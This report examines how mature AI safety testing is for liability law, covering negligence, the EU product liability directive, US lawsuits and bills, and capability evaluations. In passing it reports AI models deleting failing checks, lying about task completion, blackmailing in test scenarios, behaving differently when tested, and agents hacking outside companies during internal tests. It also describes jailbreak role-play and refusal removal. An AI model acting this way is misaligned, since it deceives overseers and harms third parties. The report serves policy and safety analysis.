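# How mature AI safety evaluation is for liability-based regulation

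## What liability law and safety testing each involve

Under liability-based regulation of artificial intelligence (AI), companies may release their systems without asking permission but must pay when those systems cause harm. In most versions, a court decides whether the company took enough care. For a company that builds AI, taking care largely means testing a system before release and protecting it against misuse, so the approach depends on safety testing, which is a young field. The approach matters most for frontier developers, the few companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, that train the most capable general-purpose models.

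### A claim for harm, step by step

Tort law lets people sue whoever wrongfully harmed them. In the United States it is mostly state law, and judges developed most of it case by case, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to Tort Law* (2023). Someone who sues for negligence must prove that the defendant owed them a duty of care, breached it, and caused them damage as a result. They must show that this is more likely than not, a much lower standard than a criminal conviction requires.

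*Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) describes a hypothetical case that illustrates the steps. A company releases a powerful model without carefully checking how people might misuse it or adding decent safeguards. Within months, a criminal uses the model to write a computer worm that does millions of dollars of damage to other people's property.

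Duty is usually easy to establish. Everyone owes reasonable care to the people their activities foreseeably put at risk. The worm's victims probably qualify, although some courts refuse on policy grounds to hold one party liable for another's crime. The company breached that duty if its testing and safeguards fell below the standard of care, which is the conduct the law requires of someone in its position.

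To prove causation, the victims must show that the damage would not have happened but for the company's breach. They will fail if the criminal could have written the worm anyway, or would have got around a reasonable safeguard. The damage must also not be too remote from the breach. A company is usually not liable for a crime that nobody could have foreseen, but a frontier developer will struggle to argue that it could not have foreseen a kind of misuse it has publicly warned about.

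The remaining element is damage, which includes physical injury and harm to property but generally excludes near misses and lost profits alone. *Negligence Liability for AI Developers* (Choi, 2024) points out that a driver who runs a red light and hits nobody may get a ticket but is not liable for negligence.

Evidence from testing matters for both breach and causation. The victims will want to know whether a proper test would have revealed that the model could write computer worms, which bears on breach, and whether the missing safeguard would have stopped this particular criminal, which bears on causation. *Liability Rules and Standards* (2024), from the US Commerce Department's NTIA, notes that test records help injured people trace how a system harmed them and help developers show that they followed a defensible process.

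### Negligence and the Hand formula

Negligence is liability for harm caused by a failure to take reasonable care. The standard is objective, so an unpaid hobbyist and a paid expert who build the same kind of model both have to know what a reasonably prudent modeller would know. Ignorance of a common technique is no excuse, but Choi adds that the reasonable modeller need not use cutting-edge research that is not yet well established in practice. This exception is important for AI safety testing, much of which is cutting-edge research.

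How much care is reasonable? The best-known answer comes from an accident in New York harbour in January 1944. A barge loaded with flour broke from its pier, drifted onto a tanker whose propeller holed it, and sank. Tugs with pumps were close by and could have kept it afloat, but the barge's attendant had gone ashore the previous afternoon and nobody was aboard to notice the leak. Judge Learned Hand (1947), in *United States v. Carroll Towing Co*, had to decide whether the owner should have kept someone on board. He reasoned that the answer turned on the probability of an accident, the gravity of the injury and the burden of the precaution, and wrote the relation as algebra. A person who skips a precaution is negligent when

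B < P × L

where B is the burden of the precaution and L is the size of the loss. Hand called P simply the probability that the barge would break away. Precautions seldom bring a risk down to zero, though, so P has to stand for the reduction in probability that the precaution brings, as the law professor Gabriel Weil, in *Efficiency, Fairness, and the Externalization of Reasonable Risks*, explains. On the facts, in a crowded wartime harbour, Hand held that the owner should have had someone aboard during working hours, and the owner had to bear a third of the cost of the sinking.

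Suppose a developer could delay a release for a few weeks to run more tests and fix any problems found. The delay would cost 50 million dollars, and the disaster it might prevent would cost 10 billion. The developer must therefore delay if doing so would cut the probability of disaster by more than 0.5 percentage points (50 million divided by 10 billion). A cut from 2 per cent to 1 per cent would reduce expected harm by 100 million dollars, so the developer should wait. A cut from 2 per cent to 1.8 per cent would reduce it by only 20 million, so the developer may release without the delay, although expected harm would still be 180 million dollars after the extra tests and fixes.

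Juries are not expected to calculate this exactly. Weil, a critic of the formula, grants that many lawyers and judges treat it as an ideal to approximate. But even an approximation requires rough estimates of how likely the disaster was and how much the extra tests would have helped, and a new AI model has no long accident record on which to base them.

### Strict liability and product liability

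If the disaster happens after that second, permissible release, the victims cannot recover for the company's failure to wait. Weil objects that negligence lets people who take reasonable risks leave strangers to bear the losses, so they take too many such risks. Strict liability makes the defendant pay whether or not it took reasonable care. The victims still have to prove causation and damage, but the court doesn't have to decide whether a delay was worth 50 million dollars. The company has its own reasons to make that calculation, since it will pay either way.

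American courts apply strict liability to a short list of abnormally dangerous activities, such as storing explosives in a populated area or keeping wild animals. They consider how large the risk is, how much care can reduce it, and how valuable and common the activity is. Van der Merwe and colleagues think frontier AI could conceivably qualify, though courts are reluctant to add to the list. *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026), from the advocacy group Future of Life Institute, offers model legislation that would impose strict liability for AI catastrophes by statute.

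Product liability is only partly strict, though it is often called strict liability. It makes a commercial seller pay for harm from a defective product, so liability depends mostly on what "defective" means. The American Law Institute's 1998 restatement of the law, reprinted in CALI's casebook chapter *Product Liability Based on Dangerous or Defective Condition*, divides defects into three categories.

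A manufacturing defect is a departure from the intended design, however careful the maker was. The casebook's example is a Ford pickup truck whose rear axle came loose. The Texas Supreme Court ordered a new trial because the trial judge had not told the jury that it must find a departure from Ford's specifications. This category fits AI badly because every copy of a model is the same, so one copy can't have a flaw that the others lack.

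A product has a design defect when a reasonable alternative design would have reduced its foreseeable risks and leaving that design out made the product not reasonably safe. For a chatbot, the alternative might be a version that stops playing along when a user describes a delusion. Lawyers call this the risk-utility test because it weighs a product's danger against its usefulness. An older test is based on what ordinary consumers expect of the product, but *The Contemporary Case for Consumer Expectations* (Clune, 2024) reports that about half of the states have dropped or restricted it in favour of risk-utility. Failure to warn is defined the same way as a design defect, with a reasonable warning in place of the alternative design.

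Choi notes that these last two categories resemble negligence, as does the Yale law professor Ketan Ramakrishnan in his 2026 article *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*. A court will want to see much the same tests whether it is judging a model's design or its developer's care. A second model bill from the Future of Life Institute (2026) would write this overlap into law by making the adequacy of testing before release a factor in whether an AI model is defective. It would also settle whether an AI model is a product, which American courts have not done. For now, in Ramakrishnan's reading, negligence is the only kind of tort liability that clearly applies to AI developers.

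### Paying afterwards or asking beforehand

The main alternative to liability is *ex ante* regulation, which applies before harm occurs. Its strictest form is licensing, under which a company may not train or release a system until an official approves it. *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell, 1984) sets out four considerations for choosing between liability and regulation: whether the authorities or the private parties know more about the risk, whether the party at fault could pay for the harm in full, whether it might escape being sued, and what each approach costs to run.

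For frontier AI, some of these considerations favour liability and others favour regulation. Companies know far more about their models than any regulator does, which favours letting them decide and holding them liable for the results. But a company cannot lose more than it is worth, and a large enough catastrophe would cost more than that. Victims may also never find out that AI was involved. Van der Merwe and colleagues give the example of a criminal using a model to help steal someone's bank login. Running costs favour liability, because courts examine only the accidents that lead to lawsuits, while a licensing office has to examine every applicant. However, a final judgment can come years after the claim.

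A licensing office has to decide in advance what counts as safe enough. The Institute for Law & AI, a research organisation, argues that approval systems struggle when experts disagree on the basics, as they do about AI. Liability lets a legislature put off that decision, but a court applying negligence still has to make it later, for a particular model and accident, using whatever tests exist.

Deployment-based liability is a company's legal responsibility for harm caused by an AI system it releases or uses. It excludes a fine for failing to publish a safety plan, because the company owes that fine even if nobody gets hurt. Much of its appeal is that it leaves companies free to experiment. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, describe a similar argument for regulating the uses of AI and sparing model makers "burdensome licensing regimes",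 though they would rather regulate large developers as companies.

The words "puts it to use" matter because companies run their strongest models internally before selling them, or without selling them at all. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) found that American and European rules in 2025 focused on systems for outside users and left gaps that could let internal systems avoid regulation. Product liability has the same gap because it requires a sale or other commercial distribution, though negligence does not. Internal use can still harm outsiders. Ramakrishnan recounts that in July 2026 an OpenAI model escaped from a test environment and hacked into another company's database.

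### Three kinds of technique

A capability evaluation tests what a model can do, especially whether it could help someone cause serious harm. Testers might give a model a copy of an old online shop with a known security hole and see whether it extracts the customer list. OpenAI reported in February 2025 that its models were close to giving novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats, and in June 2026 that one of them could give such help. The results depend on elicitation, the effort testers put into bringing out a model's full ability through prompting, tools or extra training. Too little effort makes a model look safer than it is, and Ramakrishnan notes that the best methods may be discovered only after release.

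Red-teaming is a structured attempt to make a system fail or misbehave. The target is often a safeguard, meaning anything that stops or limits harmful use, such as learned refusals, filters or account monitoring. A red-teamer might ask a chatbot how to get into a neighbour's wifi and, when it refuses, ask again while posing as a worried parent or a crime novelist. If 30 attempts in 1,000 get through, the attack success rate is 3 per cent. That rate describes the model together with its safeguards. A company that runs the model on its own servers can spot abuse and close the account. Once it publishes the model's weights, the numbers that make up the model, it can do neither, and anyone with modest skill can remove the refusals.

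Alignment training is a way of making a model safer, so it needs its own tests. Developers use it to get a model to act as they or its users intend, for instance by rewarding good answers and penalising bad ones. They then run behaviour tests to see what the model tends to do when it has a choice. For example, a tester might give a programming assistant code that fails its automatic checks, ask it to make the checks pass, and see whether it fixes the code or quietly deletes the checks. Real models do behave in such ways, and according to Ramakrishnan, companies have told the evaluation group METR of models "lying to users about task completion". More dramatic experiments, in which models resort to blackmail in invented scenarios, are harder to interpret, and researchers dispute what they mean.

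### What makes a test mature

Whether AI safety testing is good enough for a court depends on the particular test, which can be strong in one respect and very weak in another. Five questions address these respects separately, and car crash tests are a useful comparison.

1. Does the test measure what its makers say it measures? A reading from a dummy's chest should correspond to broken ribs. A written exam in virology measures knowledge, which may or may not correspond to what a beginner could do at a laboratory bench.
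2. Do others get the same result? A second team may use different prompts and better tools, and find an ability that the first team missed.
3. Does anyone know its error rate? A test can pass a dangerous model or fail a harmless one, and a developer deciding on a 50-million-dollar delay would like to know how often each happens.
4. Does it predict behaviour in use? People in cars with good scores should survive more crashes on actual roads. AI has a complication that cars do not: a model may recognise the test and behave differently because of it, a problem that researchers call evaluation awareness.
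5. Do practitioners agree on how to run it? Crash laboratories have to settle on a speed and a barrier. In AI, a risk framework from the US standards agency, which Choi quoted in 2024, admitted to a "current lack of consensus on robust and verifiable measurement methods". Without agreement of this kind, two honest experts can test the same model, reach opposite conclusions and both defend their methods in front of a jury.

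## What current and proposed liability rules ask of testing

Weak tests matter more under some liability rules than others because testing has a different role in each. In a negligence case, test records help a court decide whether the company took reasonable care. Under some product liability laws, they support a defence that depends on what tests could have found, which the company has to prove. Other statutes require companies to assess their models and publish the results, and the state can fine a company that doesn't, even if its model never hurts anyone. Under pure strict liability, a company owes the same for an accident whether it ran every known test or none, although good testing should reduce the number of accidents it has to pay for.

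Safe-harbour bills such as California's SB 813 offer some immunity to developers who accept outside checks, including testing. *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net* (Americans for Responsible Innovation, 2025) calls this approach the carrot.

### Europe's new product liability law

The most detailed of these laws is the European Union's 2024 *Directive on liability for defective products*, or *Directive (EU) 2024/2853*. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write it into national law, and with a few exceptions they may not make it stricter or milder.

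Directive (EU) 2024/2853 covers products that companies put on the market or into service after 8 December 2026. The Council of the European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2025) corrected the original wording, "after 9 December", which would have left products launched on the 9th under neither the new law nor the old one. AI models already on the market stay under the old directive of 1985, which left it unclear whether software was a product. They may not stay there for long, because a substantially modified product legally counts as a new one, even if the modification is a software update.

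The new directive settles the question about software. Its recitals, the explanatory paragraphs that help courts interpret it, list AI systems among the products it covers, whether customers download the software or use it online. The developer counts as the manufacturer. Free and open-source software is exempt only if nobody develops or supplies it as part of a business, so a company that publishes a model's weights to attract customers could not rely on the exemption.

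Only individuals can claim compensation. They can recover for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property that they don't use exclusively for work, and the destruction or corruption of private data, but not for lost profits alone.

A product is defective if it lacks the safety "that a person is entitled to expect" or that the law requires. The test is what the public at large is entitled to expect, so a victim's unusually high expectations are irrelevant. A court considers all the circumstances, including the product's foreseeable use, who its users are, and whether it can keep learning after release. Foreseeable use includes some misuse, and the recitals give the behaviour of children as an example. A chatbot company could therefore face questions about how its product responds to a distressed 14-year-old, even if its terms of service exclude anyone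 under 18. A notice that the chatbot makes mistakes would not be enough either, because a warning cannot make an otherwise defective product safe.

The directive's list of circumstances does not include testing. The list is open, so a court may still consider tests, but a developer cannot avoid liability simply by showing that it tested with care. It is liable if the model was less safe than the public could expect. Someone else's wrongdoing does little to protect it either. If a defect and a criminal's act together cause the damage, the victim can still recover the whole sum from the developer. In the negligence case of the computer worm, by contrast, the criminal's part gave the company several ways to avoid liability.

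### How test records enter a European case

The victim has to prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them. That would often be hopeless for someone outside the company, so the European Union's directive helps the victim in two ways.

One is disclosure. Suppose the parents of a teenager who harmed himself after weeks of conversation with a chatbot sue its developer. Once they present enough facts to make the claim plausible, the court must order the developer to hand over relevant evidence, as far as is necessary and proportionate. This could well include its evaluation results and red-team reports. The court can protect trade secrets, for instance by limiting who may see them. It can also require the developer to present the material in a form that an outsider can follow and to compile new documents.

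The other is a set of presumptions that the developer may rebut. A court presumes that the product was defective if the developer withholds the evidence, if the product obviously malfunctioned, or if it broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of damage. Under the last of these, a court could presume a defect because the developer didn't run a required test. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, and a code of practice fills in the details, but courts have not yet decided whether such duties count as mandatory safety rules for this purpose.

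A further presumption applies when technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove the defect or the causal link. The victim then need only show that the defect or link is likely. The European Union's recitals give machine learning as an example of such complexity, and add that the victim need not explain how the AI system works or why its workings make proof hard.

The parents might get this far with chat logs and an expert's opinion. The developer would then need evidence that its model was not defective, or that the defect did not cause the harm, and its own tests are the obvious source. So testing may decide the case even though it is not part of the definition of a defect, and unconvincing tests would hurt the developer's defense.

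### The development-risk defence

A developer that loses on all these points has one more argument about testing, called the development-risk defence. It can avoid liability by proving that "the objective state of scientific and technical knowledge" did not allow anyone to discover the defect. The defence exists so that manufacturers do not have to pay for dangers nobody could have known about.

The word "objective" narrows the defence, because what the company knew or could afford to find out is irrelevant. If a university laboratory had a method that would have revealed the flaw, the developer cannot plead that its own testers had never heard of it. American negligence law is less strict, since a reasonable developer need not use research that practitioners have not yet adopted.

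The timing is also demanding. The relevant knowledge is what was known when the product came out or while it was "within the manufacturer's control", and a manufacturer keeps control for as long as it can supply updates. Suppose a developer releases a model in March. In September, researchers publish a way of prompting it that gets past its refusals, and in November a criminal uses the method to hurt someone. The developer runs the model on its own servers and could have changed it in October. On the most natural reading of the directive, it has to show that the flaw was undiscoverable from March to November, which it can't do because the method was published in September. If only the launch date mattered, it could argue that nobody knew of the method in March.

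The developer also cannot argue that the model became defective only after launch if the cause was an update or the lack of an update needed for safety. But the release of a safer model in November does not by itself prove that the March model was defective.

How the defence will work for AI is hard to predict, because immature testing can both help and hurt developers. The less anyone knows about how to find a kind of failure, the easier it is for a developer to prove that nobody could have found it, so the defence rewards developers for working in a field with poor tests. But the defence depends on what was discoverable, and few AI failures are plainly undiscoverable. A victim's expert can nearly always say that another month of prompting with known methods would have found the failure, and the developer then has to prove that tests nobody ran would not have found it.

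The text also leaves a tension between its recitals and the defence unresolved. According to the recitals, a manufacturer that builds a product "with the ability to develop unexpected behaviour" stays responsible for the resulting harm. That describes most frontier models. A court that took the sentence seriously might interpret the defence narrowly, though recitals only guide interpretation and the defence is in the binding articles.

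This defence may not be available in every member state. Countries whose law already denied it to manufacturers may keep that rule if they notify the European Commission by 9 December 2026. Others may later remove it for specific categories of product if they can show that doing so is proportionate and serves a public interest. The same test evidence could therefore protect a developer from liability in one country but not in another.

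### The directive that Europe dropped

In 2022 the Commission proposed a companion law, the AI Liability Directive, which would have made it easier to prove fault-based claims over AI, including claims that fall outside product liability. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 as part of a drive to simplify EU law.

*Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes a European Parliament debate on 22 October 2026 about bringing back the withdrawn AI liability rules. The debate split the centrist parties that support Commission president Ursula von der Leyen. The Socialist vice-president Alex Agius Saliba called the withdrawal "a big mistake". Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, compared AI to a phone charger that explodes in someone's house, and asked for a liability act that covers the testing and development of AI as well as its sale. Arba Kokalari,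 a Swedish member of the centre-right, replied that the AI Act is already a full rulebook, parts of which are not yet in force.

Both sides have a point, but they are addressing different problems. The AI Act lets officials demand information from developers and fine them, but it does not provide compensation to anyone who has been harmed. The product liability directive does, but only to individuals and only for certain kinds of damage. Whether the harms left uncompensated justify another law depends a good deal on how often AI harms businesses, or harms people when no product has been put on sale.

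### What American courts have been asked to decide

American courts have ruled on very little of this. Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, which makes the Character.AI companion chatbots, after her 14-year-old son killed himself. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let her product liability claim go ahead, accepting that the app was a product to the extent that the claim concerned its design rather than the ideas expressed in its conversations. UIC Law Library's *AI as a Product* cites the decision as a sign that courts are starting to treat AI systems as products.

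The *Garcia* ruling decided a motion to dismiss. At that stage a judge assumes the plaintiff's allegations are true and considers whether the law would then offer a remedy, so the court did not find that the chatbot was defective or that anyone tested it badly. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, and no jury heard the case.

*Raine v. OpenAI* is more directly about testing. The parents of a 16-year-old who died by suicide sued OpenAI in San Francisco in August 2025. They allege that the company compressed months of planned safety evaluation of its model GPT-4o into one week to launch ahead of a Google product. If true, this is strong evidence of breach, but it would not establish causation. The parents would still have to persuade a jury that the skipped testing would have exposed how the chatbot handled long conversations about suicide, and that OpenAI would then have fixed the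 problem. OpenAI denies that it caused the death.

More suits followed, and many of those in California are now coordinated in a single proceeding. On 14 October 2026 the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reviews the complaints, which share counsel and long identical passages. Florida had brought a similar suit in June.

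The states' main allegation is that OpenAI deceived parents and the public by telling them its products were safe when they were not. They also allege that the company rushed from one release to the next with too little safety testing, and that users can easily get around some of its guardrails. Iowa has a separate count about how OpenAI tests autonomous agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks on their own.

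A deception claim depends on what the company has said about safety, so it requires different testing from a negligence claim. A company that calls its chatbot trustworthy needs test results that support that description, and a test that would show ordinary care may be far too narrow to do so. For example, a developer that has tested its chatbot in 500 short conversations about self-harm knows little about how it behaves in the third hour of a long one.

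In November 2026 four advocacy groups, including Public Citizen, sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX together. Platkin LLP's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law*, filed in San Francisco, relies on a California statute against unfair business practices. The groups want court orders restraining the companies, so they do not have to put a dollar amount on any particular injury. They allege that the companies know their systems do not consistently act as intended and have "no reliable method to control" them.

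Much of the plaintiffs' evidence consists of the companies' own warnings and incident disclosures. Better testing uncovers more failures, and a developer that publishes them gives future plaintiffs evidence to cite. But the complaint is so far only one side's account, and a court may doubt that a general inability to guarantee control is an unfair business practice.

### Statutes and bills in the United States

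In autumn 2026 the White House began to present liability as its alternative to new safety rules. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress in September that the best guarantee of safety is that "creators are liable for what they build and generate" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*). On 9 October the administration's new Super Intelligence Force warned companies to disclose incidents immediately and remedy any harm, but it did not specify what would happen if they didn't.

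Under existing law, liability would rest mostly on negligence, with testing as evidence of care. In *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*, Eastland (2026) found few precedents on how careful a developer has to be, or on how to divide responsibility between the developer and the business that uses its model. The main federal law against hacking requires intent, which is hard to attribute to a company whose agent acted on its own. Weil, the critic of the Hand formula, warned that agents could do things that would be crimes if a human did them, "and yet no one could be liable under current law".

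**Testing as a duty.** California's SB 53, which is already law, requires a developer to publish a report that includes the results of its catastrophic risk assessments before it releases or modifies a frontier model. According to Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?*, developers must also report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if the public is in imminent danger, and each violation can cost up to $1 million. The law sets no score that a model has to reach, and a developer can comply by conducting and publishing a rather weak assessment.

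New York's RAISE Act is similar. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* lists a safety framework, transparency reports, incident reporting and whistleblower protections as features the two laws share. A New York developer would have to produce documents, and an injured person would have to seek compensation under tort law.

At the federal level, three members of the House of Representatives released an outline of a SAFE AI Act on 19 November 2026. According to the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), the act would require safety frameworks and incident reports, and would create civil penalties for violations and emergency powers to stop a dangerous model. States could add stronger rules. One sponsor, Celeste Maloy, said developers should be able to show "they've done their homework" to outside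 checkers before wide release.

**Testing as evidence of care.** Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar have been negotiating a bill that would impose a duty of care on developers of the most advanced models. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reports that companies would have to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks. The government could also block a release, which makes the bill partly a licensing scheme. The bill would override state AI laws. The negotiators disagreed about who should run the safety tests and had not published a text by mid-September. Without the text, it is impossible to say whether victims could sue for a breach of the duty or only the government could enforce it.

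A narrower bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy would make a developer liable for hacking by its models if it had not reasonably restricted their ability to hack. Graham (2026), in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*, reports that the liability would be criminal as well as civil and would extend to those who operate the agents. To defend itself, a developer would presumably want a capability evaluation showing that it knew how well the model could hack, and red-teaming results showing that the restrictions held.

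An older proposal, the AI LEAD Act of 2025, would apply product liability to AI systems nationwide. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *AI LEAD Act One Pager* lists defective design and failure to warn among the grounds for suing. A developer would therefore defend its design against a safer alternative, and test results would be the natural way to compare the two.

The Future of Life Institute's model bill, the *Frontier AI Product Liability Act*, gives the fullest account of what good testing would involve. Under it, a court deciding whether a model was defective would consider whether the red-teamers had enough independence, expertise, time and access, and whether the developer tested its control mechanisms in realistic conditions as well as in a sandbox (a computing environment sealed off from other systems). It would also consider whether the developer tested again after a material change.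 The developer would have to keep its results for at least six years, and a court could hold any gaps in them against the developer.

The bill also limits how far a developer can rely on the state of the art. If the model fell short of the listed practices, showing that nobody else in the industry did better would not be a complete defence. This is harsher than the European defence, at least on paper. But words like "reasonable in scope, rigor, and independence" leave the hardest judgments to the court, and the bill gives no guidance on how to tell a good capability evaluation from a bad one.

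Representative Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act, released in October 2026, would hold developers responsible for harm even if they took reasonable care. *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026) reports that the draft would make it easier for third parties to sue when AI agents harm them. A developer could use its tests to argue that its model did not cause the harm, but even excellent testing would not shield it from liability if the model did.

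The Future of Life Institute's strict liability bill for catastrophes would likewise not require victims to prove negligence or a defect. The bill ignores testing, which is odd given that another of the institute's bills examines it in such detail. But the strict liability bill applies only to the worst harms, where a mistaken verdict on whether a test was adequate would leave the most people uncompensated.

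### Harm before release

Under most of these rules, companies test their models to prevent later harm, but in July 2026 a test caused harm. OpenAI confirmed that a combination of its models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, during internal testing. OpenAI described the incident as "unprecedented", according to Nextgov/FCW's *Lawmakers introduce bill mandating kill switches for AI models* (2026). About 700 agents took part, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *How to Make an AI Deal With China*. The November complaint alleges that OpenAI did not notice for days.

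The Institute for Law & AI notes that Google has since revealed similar cases, in which its Gemini models hacked three companies during tests in May, and that Anthropic has disclosed four cases in which its Claude models got into outside systems without permission during testing.

The new European directive would probably not have helped Hugging Face even if it had already applied. A manufacturer escapes liability if it proves that it neither placed the product on the market nor put it into service. Internal use isn't automatically excluded, since the definition of a manufacturer includes a company that makes a product for its own use. But putting a product into service means using it for the first time in the Union in the course of business, and it is doubtful that an experiment on American servers counts. Even if a court decided that it did, Hugging Face could not claim, because it is a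 company and only individuals can. Its users could claim for private data that the agents destroyed or corrupted, but not for data that only leaked.

American product liability has much the same limit, but negligence doesn't. Hugging Face could argue that OpenAI owed reasonable care to anyone whose computers its agents might foreseeably reach. The court would then examine whether the agents had a route to the internet during OpenAI's test, who was watching them, and how quickly someone could have shut them down.

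A long record of thorough evaluations would do little to help OpenAI in such a case, and might even hurt it. In a test of hacking ability, good elicitation means deliberately getting the model to hack as capably as it can, so a developer that tests more aggressively also needs better containment. A rule that rewards thorough testing regardless of how safely the company tests could make such accidents more likely.

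Several proposals would apply before a model is released. The Hawley–Murphy bill covers both the developer and the operator of an agent, which are the same company in an internal test. Under the Future of Life Institute's product liability bill, a company that runs a model for its own use is a deployer. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026) describes a duty to report to the government on catastrophic risks from internal use, but this would not compensate anyone.

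The European Commission is looking into the incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic under the AI Act. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute told Jahangir (2026), in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, that members of the European Parliament see a legislative gap, because neither the public nor European businesses are fully protected when large AI companies run experiments that cause harm. Van Sparrentak's proposed act would close this gap by covering testing and development. After the breach, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, suggested a similar idea, a liability framework for companies whose models can carry out cyberattacks on their own.

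## Tests of dangerous capabilities

Whether a developer should have delayed a release or added a safeguard depends on what its model could do, and on whether the developer knew that or could have found out. Developers usually find out through capability evaluations. By December 2025, twelve companies had published safety frameworks. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) found that nine of these frameworks included capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which a company promises stronger protection. Companies most often set them for biological weapons, cyberattacks and automated AI research.

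Biology is the hardest of these areas to test because testers can't ask a volunteer to make a dangerous pathogen such as smallpox. They can test hacking more directly, by letting a model break into a copy of an online shop.

### From a threat to a release decision

Suppose a company wants to know whether its new model could help an amateur make a dangerous virus. Its staff begin with a threat model, which describes how the harm would happen, including who the amateur is, what they already know, where they would get stuck, and which of those problems a chatbot could solve. The company will not test for a danger that its staff miss at this stage. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored twelve AI companies' safety frameworks against practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Most companies scored close to zero on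 commitments to look for risks that nobody had yet identified.

The staff then choose tasks to stand in for the dangerous activity. A written virology exam is cheap, and the company can repeat it for every new version of the model, but it doesn't test the hand skills that laboratory work needs. Having people make a harmless virus in a laboratory tests those skills but takes months. A compromise is to have people write an experimental plan, some with the model and some without, and ask experts to grade the plans.

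The next step is elicitation, which means bringing out a model's full ability. A model trained to refuse questions about viruses may fail a virology exam even if it could answer the questions, so testers often use a version without the refusals. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 describes using such a "helpful-only" version to test how well the model could run a covert influence campaign. Testers also try different prompts, connect the model to software tools, and sometimes train it further. Companies said they intended to bring out a model's full ability in only seven of the twelve frameworks.

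These tests are hard to score. A computer marking an exam may reject a correct answer because of its format. When experts mark an experimental plan, they have to judge whether it would work without trying it, and they may well disagree.

The company then compares the scores with its threshold, which is usually a phrase such as "meaningful" help to a novice. A score of 64 per cent on a virology exam doesn't show whether a model's help is meaningful. Stelling and colleagues gave every company less than 25 per cent for defining how much risk it would accept, and found that thresholds often relied on words like "severe" without any measurable condition. They assessed only what companies had written down, so their scores may understate what companies do.

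Finally, managers decide whether to release the model, add safeguards, restrict it to vetted customers or hold it back. They have a lot of discretion, because under most frameworks the company "may consider" drastic steps such as pausing development, or will take them "as appropriate". A court would therefore often find little to enforce in a developer's own policy.

### What a failed test proves

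A model that breaks into a well-defended computer during a test has the ability to do so, even if it fails in later tests. A failure proves much less, because the testers may have worded the prompt badly, given the model the wrong tools or stopped too early. They can conclude only that they did not bring out the ability with the effort they made.

A common reason testers miss an ability is that they try too few times. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) mentions an experiment in which the models' highest-scoring answers were rare, so the models could do the tasks but seldom did. If a model solves a problem once in 50 attempts on average, a tester who tries once has a 98 per cent chance of seeing it fail, but a criminal who tries 100 times has an 87 per cent chance of getting at least one correct answer (1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰).

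A criminal using a model that answers correctly once in 50 attempts still has to recognise the correct answer. This is easy in hacking, where an attack either works or doesn't. In biology, it may take weeks of laboratory work, and a novice has little idea which answer to try first. The same success rate is therefore more dangerous in a hacking model than in one that teaches virology, and reporting only an average score hides this difference.

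Elicitation also has no natural stopping point. A sensible rule is to put in at least as much effort as the attackers in the threat model would, but the company has to guess how hard they would try.

In a lawsuit, a victim's expert can show that a dangerous capability was discoverable by eliciting it with methods that were available before release. Even a hundred failed attempts by the developer don't prove that it was undiscoverable. The developer can still argue that its effort to find the capability was reasonable, which is enough in negligence but probably not for Europe's development-risk defence.

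### Whether benchmarks measure what they claim to

A pass can also be misleading, because the model may have seen the answers during training or the task may have little to do with the ability the testers care about. A test has construct validity if it measures what it is supposed to measure.

Bean and colleagues checked how much attention researchers pay to construct validity, or whether a test measures what it is meant to measure, when they build benchmarks (standard sets of tasks with a scoring rule). They began with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing. A keyword search cut these to 2,189, and an AI model screened out all but 522. A team of 29 experts then read those, kept 445, and answered 21 questions about each.

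Most papers (78 per cent) defined what they were measuring, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. "Harmlessness", for example, means different things to different people. Fewer than a tenth of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. Only 53 per cent of the papers gave any evidence that the benchmark measured what it was meant to, and only 16 per cent used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty to compare results. In the rest, a reader can't tell whether a model scored two points higher because it is better or by chance.

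These figures are slightly uncertain, because a single expert did the main coding for most papers, and when two experts coded the same 46 papers, their agreement was only moderate. Still, it would take a great many errors to turn 16 per cent into a majority. A bigger limitation is that the review covers academic benchmarks up to 2024, few of which test dangerous abilities, and leaves out the tests that companies build for themselves, which could be better or worse.

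Some of the flaws are easy to overlook. Bean and colleagues give the example of a mathematics exam that students sit without calculators, so its setters choose easy numbers. A model that does well on it may still struggle with larger numbers. Researchers also wrote new questions similar to those in another popular set of school mathematics problems, and models did significantly worse on them, probably because the originals had leaked into the training data.

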